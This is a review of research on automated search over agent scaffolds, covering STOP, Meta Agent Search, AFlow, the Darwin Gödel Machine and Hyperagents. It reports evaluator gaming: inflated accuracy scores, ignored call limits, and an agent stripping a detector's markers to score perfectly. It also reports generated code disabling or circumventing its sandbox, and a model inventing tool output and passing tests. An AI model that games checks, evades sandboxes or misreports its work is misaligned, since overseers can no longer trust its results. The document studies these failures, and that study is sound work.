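# Automated search over agent designs and what it selects for

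## How software searches for better agent designs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on a huge body of writing and then usually freezes. On its own, a model can answer a question but cannot open a file, run a test or look up what it did an hour ago. An agent is a language model plus the ordinary software that lets it do such things: the instructions (prompts) that precede each task, the tools the model can call, a memory it can read back, and the code that decides when to call the model again. That software is called the agent's scaffold, or "harness" in many papers.

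Most agents run in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task, and the model outputs an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it is done or reaches a limit on time or money. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with such a coding agent, which has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its prompt specifies a folder of code, a problem to fix and how to run the tests.

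Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking them. SWE-bench, a common one for coding, gives the agent a software project and a description of something to fix. Other benchmarks consist of school mathematics questions, or reading passages with known answers. The evaluator turns an agent's behaviour into a number. It may be a set of software tests, a comparison with an answer key, or another language model acting as judge.

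Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's score. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) reports results for GPT-3.5 on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics questions in several languages. The model got 28% right when the scaffold only told it to reason step by step, 39% when the scaffold had several copies of the model debate the answer, and 53% with a scaffold that another program had written. Automated search over agent designs tries to produce such gains with software that edits a scaffold, scores the result, saves it, and uses the saved results to make the next edit.

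### The basic loop

Hu and colleagues divide any search over agent designs into a search space (the designs it can express), a search algorithm (how it explores them) and an evaluation function (how it scores them). Their method, Meta Agent Search, uses models that are long out of date, but later systems follow the same basic outline.

The search starts with an archive, a stored collection of agent designs and their scores. Hu and colleagues filled it with designs that people had published, five for one benchmark and seven for the others. One design samples five answers and combines them. Another has the model criticise and revise its own answer, up to five times. Each design is a short Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. A framework of fewer than 100 lines supplies basic functions, such as calling the model.

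The meta-agent is the agent that writes or edits other agents during a search. Here it was GPT-4, with a long prompt that contained a description of the benchmark, the framework code, examples of common coding mistakes, the whole archive and an instruction to maximise the score by proposing "interestingly new agents". It replied with its reasoning, a name and the code for one new agent, then reviewed its proposal twice, first for novelty and errors and then against the list of mistakes.

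The program then runs the new agent on the search set, the tasks whose scores guide the search. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The agent goes into the archive with its score, whether good or bad, and the next round begins. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC, a collection of visual grid puzzles, and 30 on each of four other benchmarks. To save money, they ran the new agents on GPT-3.5. A run cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks.

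The search used only 20 puzzles for ARC, 32 questions for graduate-level science and 128 for each of the rest. For the final figures, Hu and colleagues tested the agents on 60, 166 and 800 questions, respectively, that the search had not used. In reading comprehension the best discovered agent scored 79.4 against 65.8 for the best human design, and in mathematics it led by 14.4 points. The gain in science was smaller, at 34.6% against 31.6%, with a margin of error of about three points on each score.

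The winning agent on ARC shows how a design builds up over several rounds. It writes five candidate solutions and keeps those that solve at least one of the worked examples. It then collects criticism from a model told to imitate a human reviewer, and from three more told to be experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It revises each candidate up to three times and passes the best three to a final model call, which writes the answer. Hu and colleagues trace the feedback ideas to rounds 5, 11 and 12, and none of them scored well at first. In the published code, one line breaks the collected criticism into separate words before each revision, removes repeats and joins the rest in no fixed order, so the revising model received a jumble of words instead of advice. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt. The agent still won, scoring 13.7% against 8.0% for the best human design, though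 the margins of error overlap. Because the evaluator measures only the total score, a defect that lowers it by a few points can remain.

The loop may not depend on the meta-agent learning from the archive. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by changing what the meta-agent sees. When its prompt contained the full archive, the best agent on the search set scored 41.2% on held-out MGSM questions. The score was 51.8% when the meta-agent saw only the seven starting designs and none of its own earlier attempts, and 53.5% when it saw the seven best designs so far. Averaged over four benchmarks, the three versions scored 52.2%, 55.9% and 55.2%, so writing agents without seeing the earlier attempts and keeping the best did about as well as anything. These are averages of three runs with a wide spread. Still, Hu and colleagues report a similar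 hint in their appendix. When they began with an empty archive, the mathematics score rose from 53.4% to 67.5%, although the scores on the other three benchmarks fell.

### What the search may edit

The narrowest searches rewrite only the prompts. Hu and colleagues tested one such method on MGSM, where it scored 30.6%. Meta Agent Search, which can rewrite the agent's whole program, scored 53.4%.

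A wider search also edits the workflow, the sequence of model calls and the code that links them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, fix the model, its randomness setting and its output format. They let the search change the prompts, the linking code and the choice of ready-made building blocks, which they call operators: one generates an answer, one reviews and revises it, one combines several answers, one runs tests, and so on. The search grows a tree in which every node is a complete workflow and every branch is an edit. The root is a nearly blank template. In each round the program draws a parent, the workflow it will edit next, from the top scorers plus the template, with probability

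$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$ in percentage points, $s_{\max}$ is the best score, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The first term guarantees every candidate a minimum chance of being picked, and the second favours high scores. If three candidates score 90, 85 and 80, the formula picks them about 76%, 16% and 8% of the time, so the weakest is still picked about once every 12 rounds.

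A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) then edits the parent. Its prompt includes every earlier edit to that workflow, whether each one raised or lowered the score, and logs of the workflow's answers beside the expected ones. The program runs the edited workflow, the child, five times on the search set, averages the scores, and adds the result to the parent's record, so the model will see which edits failed if the search returns to that parent. After 20 rounds, or earlier if the top scores stop rising, the program returns the best workflow. In one run on grade-school word problems, round 5 added a review step that replaced carefully derived answers without doing any reasoning, and round 14 added a rewording step that focused too heavily on discounts. Both edits lowered accuracy, and the search kept the resulting workflows in its tree but did not build on them.

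AFlow builds its search set by running the blank template five times and keeping the problems on which the score varies most. This focuses the search on problems where a different scaffold might change the result, but it also means that the search score does not estimate ordinary performance. On held-out questions from six benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, AFlow averaged 80.3, against 76.0 for the best human design and 72.8 for a bare call to the model. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2 in the same comparison, below the bare call. This result differs greatly from the one in the original Meta Agent Search paper, but it deserves some caution because a competitor ran the comparison and used a different model.

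Later work applies the tree method to other parts of the scaffold. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies it to "skills", structured packages that equip an agent for a kind of task, and searches over a package's structure separately from its wording.

A search can also cover the agent's entire codebase. An agent that codes well can make the edits itself, so that the agent and meta-agent are the same program, called a self-referential agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, although the agent can't change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other variants: Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a job. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Gödel Agent and a later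 system, Hyperagents, with making the editing procedure itself editable. Most scaffold searches leave the model's weights frozen because retraining a model takes far more computation than rewriting a prompt, but some systems let a model produce its own training data or weight updates.

### From proof to measurement

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) made the idea rigorous. A Gödel machine starts with a program in two parts, one that acts on the world and one that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically its expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof, until it proves that switching to one now yields higher utility than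 keeping the current program. The machine then makes the switch, which may replace the proof searcher too.

This rule is less short-sighted than it looks. Leaving the program alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching beats leaving is also a proof that waiting is not worth it. Schmidhuber shows that every accepted rewrite is therefore globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. (His utility function allows for actions that extend the machine's own lifespan, so a rewrite that kept the machine running longer could qualify on that ground.)

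The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. For agents built on language models, the practical obstacle is larger than the logical one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of an extra testing tool, which may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the model was trained. Nobody can work out from the code which will happen, so the tool has to be tried.

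Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, did try it, with GPT-4. Their object of study is an improver, a program $I$ that takes a scoring function $u$, a draft solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a better solution. The first improver simply asks the model for several revisions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can serve as its own draft solution, provided there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score one by how well its outputs do, on average, over a set $D$ of ordinary tasks:

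$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

On the right, each improver receives its own code and this score, and returns its successor. No step proves that the successor is better, so it can be worse than its parent. An improver that is good at the tasks is not necessarily good at rewriting improvers.

The tasks were small algorithmic puzzles, mainly recovering a hidden pattern from noisy strings of bits. Average scores on fresh instances rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 proposed beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, all established methods in computer science. An improver developed on the bit puzzle also worked on five other problems without further changes. It raised the score from 21.2% to 75.1% on one (random logical formulae), but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another. Weaker models gained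 much less. With GPT-3.5, only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%.

STOP also produced early examples of evaluator gaming, which means raising the score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. One scoring function counted matches between predictions and correct answers and divided by the number of answers. Some improved code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the function reported an accuracy of over 1000%, because Python's numerical library compares every prediction with every answer when one array is a column and the other is a row. A separate problem was that nothing at first enforced the limits on how many model calls a program could make. Most of the generated programs kept to the limits anyway, but the few that ignored them scored higher, and the improver picked those.

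### Four points where selection acts

In the call-limit case, a program first broke the limits, and the search then selected it. These are separate events, and the distinction matters for what follows. An agent search makes selections at four points.

| System | Which edits the search proposes | Which children it admits | Which parents it chooses | Which agent its designers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
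| Gödel machine | Any rewrite its proof searcher can generate | Only a rewrite with a proof | The running program | The running program |
| STOP | Revisions that GPT-4 writes for the current improver | Only the one the improver returns | The current improver | The last improver |
| Meta Agent Search | New designs from GPT-4, with the whole archive in view | Every design, after up to five repair attempts | None in particular | For tests on other models, the three best on held-out puzzles |
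| AFlow | Edits from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the parent's record in view | Every child | A weighted draw from the top scorers and the template | The best on the search set |

The language model proposes designs before any of them are scored, so the proposals reflect the model and its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues put generated code in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent revisions of the first improver. In 0.42% of them, the code switched the sandbox off or got around it. When the code included a warning against doing so, the rate was 0.46%, a difference well within chance. A search that tries a few dozen edits might never produce such a program, while one that tries thousands almost certainly will. What happens to the program then depends on the later steps of the search.

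The search program decides which new agents to add to its archive. Meta Agent Search adds all of them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine adds only those that run and can still edit code. Admission can therefore act as a test even when no one thinks of it as one, because an agent that can't edit code can't continue a self-referential search, however good it is at other work. The program then chooses which archived agents to build on, and the rules for this choice vary considerably in how much they favour the best agent so far.

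Reporting can mislead more than the other steps, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. El and colleagues chose agents by their score on the search set and then tested them on held-out questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the chosen agents averaged between 74.7% and 76.6% on the search set and between 65.8% and 67.8% on the held-out questions. Some of that drop may have occurred because the search set happened to contain easier questions, but choosing the highest scorers also tends to produce a drop. To test whether ARC agents work with other models, Hu and colleagues chose the three agents with the best held-out accuracy. Because this used the held-out puzzles for selection, the GPT-3.5 figures for those three agents are likely to be somewhat too high.

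### Rewarded, unscored and penalised properties

How selection affects a property of an agent depends on how that property affects the score. A property is rewarded if it raises the score, as checking arithmetic does on a mathematics benchmark, and penalised if it lowers the score. A designer may penalise a property on purpose, such as long running time, but penalties also arise by accident. In STOP, respecting the call limits lowered the score while nothing enforced them. An unscored property has no effect on the score, so two agents that differ only in that property score the same. Refusing harmful requests is unscored on a set of grid puzzles, because none of the puzzles involves a harmful request. It could be penalised on a benchmark of security tasks if a cautious agent refused some of the legitimate ones.

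A search can change a property it doesn't score, because that property may be linked to one it rewards. Meta Agent Search scored only performance, and Hu and colleagues list cost among the objectives they left out. El and colleagues found that the agents their meta-agents designed cost more per question, on average, than the human designs in the starting archive. Extra model calls are an easy way to gain a few points, and they also raise the cost. An unscored property may also change by accident. If one edit deletes a safety instruction while adding a useful tool, the child scores higher because of the tool, and its descendants lack the instruction until a later edit happens to restore it.

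Researchers disagree about which of these effects dominates. Some think search accumulates real engineering improvements, such as better tools and more careful checking, which should carry over to tasks not used in the search. Others think search selects whatever raises the score, so a trick that fools the evaluator survives just as well as a sound repair worth the same number of points. A third view is that the language model's edits are mostly undirected and seldom fix the failure they were meant to fix, so the gains come largely from trying many edits and keeping those that score best.

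## The view that search finds better engineering

People who think agent search accumulates real engineering skill argue from what benchmarks require. On SWE-bench, an agent has to fix a fault in a real software project so that hidden tests pass. It fails if it opens the wrong file or if its fix breaks something else. A search that keeps agents that pass more of these tasks should mostly keep better tools and more careful procedures, because those are the usual ways to pass.

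The argument goes further for a self-referential agent, which edits its own scaffold. The scaffold is a folder of Python code, and improving it, like solving a SWE-bench task, means reading the code, deciding what to change and changing it without breaking the rest. So an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at editing itself, and its children should start with both improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare this to science, where each discovery makes later ones possible. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, states the claim without qualification in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*: "improved performance on coding challenges means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

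### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with an archive of one agent, which has a command shell and a file editor. The editor is deliberately basic and can only show or overwrite a whole file, so to change one line of a thousand-line file the model has to rewrite all thousand lines.

The models' weights stay frozen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, edits the scaffold in both main experiments and also attempts the tasks in the SWE-bench one. The second experiment uses Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, which the much cheaper o3-mini attempts. Each experiment runs for 80 rounds and produces one child per round.

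The program starts each round by drawing a parent from the archive. Agents that score well and have few working children are more likely to be drawn, but every agent with room to improve has some chance.

To diagnose a failure, the program gives a different model, OpenAI's o1, a benchmark task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code, a log of what the parent did, the change it submitted, and the hidden tests and their results. The prompt asks o1 for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written like a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file against a project. The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding job, except that it edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes the child.

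The program tests the child on the benchmark in stages to save money. The first 10 tasks show whether the child can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for 200 in total. Polyglot has only the first two stages, and a child needs over 40% on the first 10 tasks to reach the second. The program then admits every child that can still edit code to the archive, however low its score. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

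The agent cannot change the evaluator or the diagnosis step, and the diagnosis prompt probably has a large influence. In it, the researchers advise, for example, that tools should work in any project and that the code should avoid endless loops. They also tell o1 not to propose fixes that help with only one issue, so some of the edits' generality may come from this instruction and not from selection. The prompt includes the hidden tests, so o1 could in principle pass on answers for the agent to store. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. Other researchers have since used the DGM's logs to examine whether the edits repair the failures that prompted them.

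### What the edits changed

The best SWE-bench agent descends from the first one through a series of fairly ordinary improvements. One edit added a check of the agent's work before submission. If the change is empty or alters only test files, the scaffold restores the project to its original state and tries again, up to three attempts in total, with a note that earlier attempts produced nothing usable. Another edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines, and a later one let it replace a particular piece of text without changing the rest of the file. Other edits made the scaffold produce several complete solutions, ask a model to pick the best, and show each new attempt what the previous ones had done. Sakana AI describes this last feature as a history of what the agent has tried and why it failed.

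Developers who build coding agents by hand use similar devices, which is part of the case for this view, since the search found on its own what experienced people also consider good practice. The implementation is rougher, though. The submission check recognises test files by how their path starts or ends, so it misses those deep inside a project's folders. Astropy, an astronomy library and one of the three projects that supply the 200 SWE-bench tasks, keeps its tests in such places. The first 60 tasks all come from the other two projects, Django and Sphinx, where the check works, so the early stages would not have exposed the gap.

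### The DGM's results and ablations

On SWE-bench the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent with verified results as of April 2025 solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same model. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used. The first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%.

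The first agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the search tasks were no easier for it, and the drop from 38.0% on those tasks to 30.7% on the full set probably reflects some luck or some fitting to the search tasks. Most of the gain remained on the full set. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% has no such check within that benchmark, because it was measured on tasks that also guided the search. It also comes from a single run, and with 200 tasks, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points in either direction.

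Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the design to test which ones matter. In one version the original agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. Another had no archive, and the newest agent that could still edit code always produced the next one. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent in it as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
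|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The second row bears most directly on the claim that coding skill feeds back into editing skill. Letting the editor improve added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The version with the fixed editor gained quickly at first and then levelled off, but it still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore required only an archive, a benchmark and the model's existing ability to write code.

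The last column shows the viability of each version's edits, meaning the share that yield a working agent, and suggests how a better editor might help. Over 80 rounds, these figures correspond to about 41 working children for the full DGM and 26 for the fixed editor. The improved editors produced broken agents less often, so the search had more candidates to choose from. That is a gain in skill, though a more modest one than having better ideas about what to change. The comparison also favours the full DGM because its run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on each of the first two ablations. The cheaper versions might have narrowed the gap with the same money, but their early levelling-off suggests they would not have closed it.

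Removing the archive hurt performance the most. On Polyglot, the version without it made no progress because every later edit built on one bad edit. The full DGM could recover from such edits. In the ancestry of its best SWE-bench agent, the edits in rounds 4 and 56 lowered the score, so a search that discarded every agent that scored lower than its parent would have lost that lineage. The best agent also outperformed the first one with other models and on the other benchmark, though the size of the gain varied considerably.

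### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system at about the same time. Their first agent is far better equipped than the DGM's, with three specialist sub-agents, a tool that summarises the archive, and an overseer. The overseer is a separate model call that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck and can cancel its work. In each round, the best agent so far, rather than a randomly sampled parent, reads the archive, picks an improvement and implements it. The ranking combines benchmark results with running time and cost.

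Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14, and the final agent scored 51%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9 and 27% again in round 13. With only 50 tasks, chance moves a score by about seven points in either direction, so many of the individual changes mean little, but the overall rise is too large to dismiss. Scores on the other benchmarks changed less between the first agent and the last, rising from 82% to 91% on file editing, from 35% to 40% on finding where a piece of code is defined, and from 65% to 71% on competitive programming.

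Some of the edits closely match the DGM's. This agent also began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon acquired tools that change selected lines. In round 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of Python code, which Robeyns and colleagues suspect worked partly because most of their tasks were in Python. Two independent searches repaired the same weakness, which is some evidence for the engineering view. The evidence is not very strong, because in both cases researchers had put the weakness there and the same version of Claude wrote the repairs.

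Robeyns and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own headline figure. They stopped each task after five minutes, which probably held the first agent's score below what the model could manage, and much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. Part of the rise from 17% therefore came from helping the agent work within the time limit. This is still an engineering gain, but it would have been smaller if the search had started with a more capable agent.

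Robeyns and colleagues also ran the search on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where it achieved very little. OpenAI's o3-mini, working alone at its highest effort setting, answers 87% of the mathematics questions and 79% of the science questions correctly, while the agent built around it averaged 76% over the two. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that the reasoning steps added by later edits interrupted a model that already reasoned well. Their results suggest that search improves agents when the model lacks something that software can supply, such as a precise way to edit files, and does much less when the model's reasoning is the limit.

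Robeyns and colleagues' agent also struggled to produce original ideas. Its early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of the ideas that followed. The DGM's archive guards against this by letting the search return to older designs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imitated Robeyns and colleagues' approach with the version that always edits the best agent. That version finished about 10 points below the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 below on Polyglot.

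The cost of running a benchmark on every child agent limits all of this work. *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* describes a cheaper method in which a language model ranks the proposed edits and only the most promising ones are tested. The method raised the pass rate of gpt-5-mini by over 11% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. But it weakens the engineering argument, which relies on tests that are hard to pass without doing the work, because an edit the model ranks highly may not work.

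### Hyperagents

An agent that gets better at coding tasks plausibly gets better at editing its own code too, but this is hard to believe for other kinds of task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), working largely at Meta, give the example of poetry, where learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to edit code. They also object to the DGM's diagnosis step because people wrote it and the agent cannot improve it.

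A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the benchmark tasks, and a meta-agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the first version, the task agent makes one model call and returns the output. The meta-agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code in a given folder, and it can look at earlier results and see how many rounds remain. The archive works much as in the DGM. As in the DGM, the hyperagent cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model or the rule for choosing parents.

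The revised version of the paper reports the median of five runs for each method. On Polyglot, hyperagents rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about as large as the DGM's. Dropping the handmade diagnosis therefore reduced the gain little, even in the domain it was designed for.

The more interesting tests are outside coding. In one job, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a leading machine-learning conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. During the search, the robot only had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function to make the robot's body rise as high as possible. Each run covered both jobs for 100 rounds. The figures below come from tasks the search had not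 used, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Version | Paper review, correct predictions | Robot reward, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original meta-agent makes every edit | 0% (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0% (0–56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| DGM, unchanged | 0% (0–51) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM, diagnosis adapted by hand | 59% (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
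| Existing human design | 63% | 0.348 |

The paper-review column contains zeros because the starting agent did not give its answers in the required format. Tossing a coin would get about half of these predictions right, so a large part of the rise to 71% comes from learning to give answers in that format. The fair comparison is with the existing reviewer, which scores 63%, a figure within the confidence interval for hyperagents.

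The robot result is small in points but is better evidence of what the agents had learned. The obvious choice, rewarding height directly, produces a robot that stands as tall as it can and stays there. Jumping would take it higher, but it must crouch first, which that reward discourages. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, although the search had tested them only on walking. The hand-adapted DGM often wrote rewards that only got the robot to stand tall.

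The table's evidence that hyperagents outperform the DGM is weaker than it appears. The unchanged DGM has a diagnosis prompt about GitHub issues, so it was almost certain to fail at judging papers. After people rewrote the prompt, it scored lower than hyperagents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hyperagents adapted without the human help the DGM needed, but did not clearly outperform the version people had adapted. The comparison with the fixed meta-agent is stronger evidence for hyperagents, which did significantly better on both tasks even though that version had the same freedom to edit the task agent.

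Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured editing skill directly. They took a meta-agent, stopped it from changing itself, and let it make up to $k$ new versions of a task agent $A$. The result is the gain of the best version over the starting one:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\dots,A_k\}} \mathrm{score}(A') - \mathrm{score}(A)$$

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues picked the best version with one set of tasks and measured the gain on another, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, which none of the earlier runs had involved. With 50 attempts, the original meta-agent had a median gain of 0. Meta-agents taken from the paper-review and robot runs, together with their task agents, gained 63 percentage points. Moving only the meta-agent gave a gain of 62 points and moving only the task agent gave 10, so most of the improvement was in the editing procedure.

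The researchers found in the code that the meta-agents had built a log that tracks scores across rounds and works out whether they are rising. The meta-agents had also started to keep notes. In one, they recorded that a certain version judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, and proposed combining it with a more balanced one. These are general methods of organised trial and error, which would explain why they helped with mathematics grading.

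Here too the starting agent scored 0 because of the answer format, so the measure combines skill at improving an agent with skill at getting it to answer in the right format. Two follow-up experiments help separate these skills. In the first, searches ran for 200 rounds with a meta-agent that could change itself. The search from the original hyperagent reached 61% on mathematics grading and the search from the transferred hyperagents reached 64%. The difference was not significant, so the transferred skill mostly made the search faster. In the second, the search began with an existing human-designed grader and raised its score from 67% to 70% on the test tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the whole benchmark. That four-point gain on a good design is useful, but much smaller than the 63-point gain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating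 improvement.

### Whether a better score means a better editor

In this view, improvements compound only if an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at producing improved agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this a key assumption of their work. They suggest a later system could change the tasks along with the agents, so self-improvement would not depend on one fixed objective.

In the hyperagent experiments, the assumption failed outside coding. The hand-adapted DGM agents had learned to judge papers reasonably well, but when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had them produce mathematics graders, their median gain was 0. This may be partly because the test kept a diagnosis step that the agents could not change.

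*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement even in coding, where the assumption that the two go together ought to be safest. It proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants perform. By this measure, an agent that solves 45% of the tasks but whose children solve 30% would be a worse parent than one that solves 35% but whose children solve 50%. The method estimates descendants' performance during the search, uses the estimate to choose which agents to develop, and outperforms earlier self-improving coding systems on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

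Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had a similar idea when they chose which hyperagents to carry over to mathematics grading. They did not take the top scorers. They ranked each agent $i$ by

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \sum_{j \in D(i)} (s_j - s_i)\; 0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants, $s$ is a score and $d(i,j)$ is the number of edits between the two agents. A child that beats the agent by 10 points adds 6 to the sum before averaging, and a grandchild that beats it by 10 adds 3.6. They considered only agents with at least three descendants, to reduce noise.

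These findings weaken the assumption but don't refute the view. If some agents are reliably better ancestors than others, then editing skill is a property that a search can select for, and the benchmark score is a poor guide to it. The DGM's best lineage, which included two drops in score, fits that reading. A search that relies on the score alone will sometimes build on the wrong agents and use more resources to get the same result.

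Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient evidence of progress. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the search loop could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. They saw a small example in a side experiment that scored agents on whether they fabricated tool output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

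## The view that search finds whatever the score counts

The agent that removed the detector's markers supports a less hopeful view of agent search, in which selection cannot separate skill from evaluator gaming and keeps whichever is cheaper to find. The argument starts from the selection rule, which receives a number for each agent and no information about how the agent earned it. Write that number as

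$$s(a) = q(a) + g(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is the part of the score that agent $a$ earns by doing the task well and $g(a)$ is the part it gains in any other way, such as exploiting a fault in the evaluator. The search compares agents by $s$ alone, so which of the two grows depends on which kind of edit comes up more often. Suppose one edit in 50 makes a real repair, one in 10 exploits a fault, and both are worth the same. On average the search then needs 50 rounds to produce its first repair and 10 to produce its first exploit. The gap widens if the repair takes several edits that raise the score only in combination.

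This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Zhang, Hu and colleagues quote it in their paper on the DGM, in the wording the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A benchmark score is a fair guide to skill among agents that people wrote in good faith, because hardly any of them fool the benchmark. A search generates many agents that nobody would have written and picks the highest scorers, which will include any that fool the benchmark.

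Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, states a more exact version with two conditions. A search tends to satisfy the score instead of the real aim if it can learn what the score rewards and if satisfying the score is easier than achieving the aim. This view differs from the engineering view on the second condition. On SWE-bench, there may be no easier way to pass most of the hidden tests than to fix the fault. If most evaluators are like that, the two views predict nearly the same results. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they are, noting that the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents all keep their evaluation criterion fixed, which leaves them open to judges' biases and to gaming.

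### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use experiment

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the DGM's agents, sometimes makes up tool use. When the text it is working from grows very long, it may write out a command and a plausible result as ordinary prose without running anything. In one log, it reported that six Django tests had passed in a thousandth of a second and explained why they were so fast, though no test had run. Sakana AI points out that the made-up log then becomes part of the text the agent works from, so the agent later proceeds as if its changes had passed.

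Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. They kept the main experiment's settings but replaced the score. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, since they reasoned that an agent that invents tool output on one task will probably do so on others. An agent earned one point on a task if its log showed no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was its average over the three tasks.

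Whenever an agent used a tool, the scaffold wrote markers into the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool call, and the detector counted the call as invented. The agents could not see the detector's code while they edited themselves. They could edit the code that wrote the markers, though they had instructions to leave the markers alone.

The agents in one lineage worked on the problem itself. They first improved the record of tool calls so that the scaffold could better detect invented ones, then tried several remedies. One deleted an invented call from the model's output when the scaffold determined that no tool had run. The best agent in this lineage, number 96, scored 1.67, or about five of the six points available.

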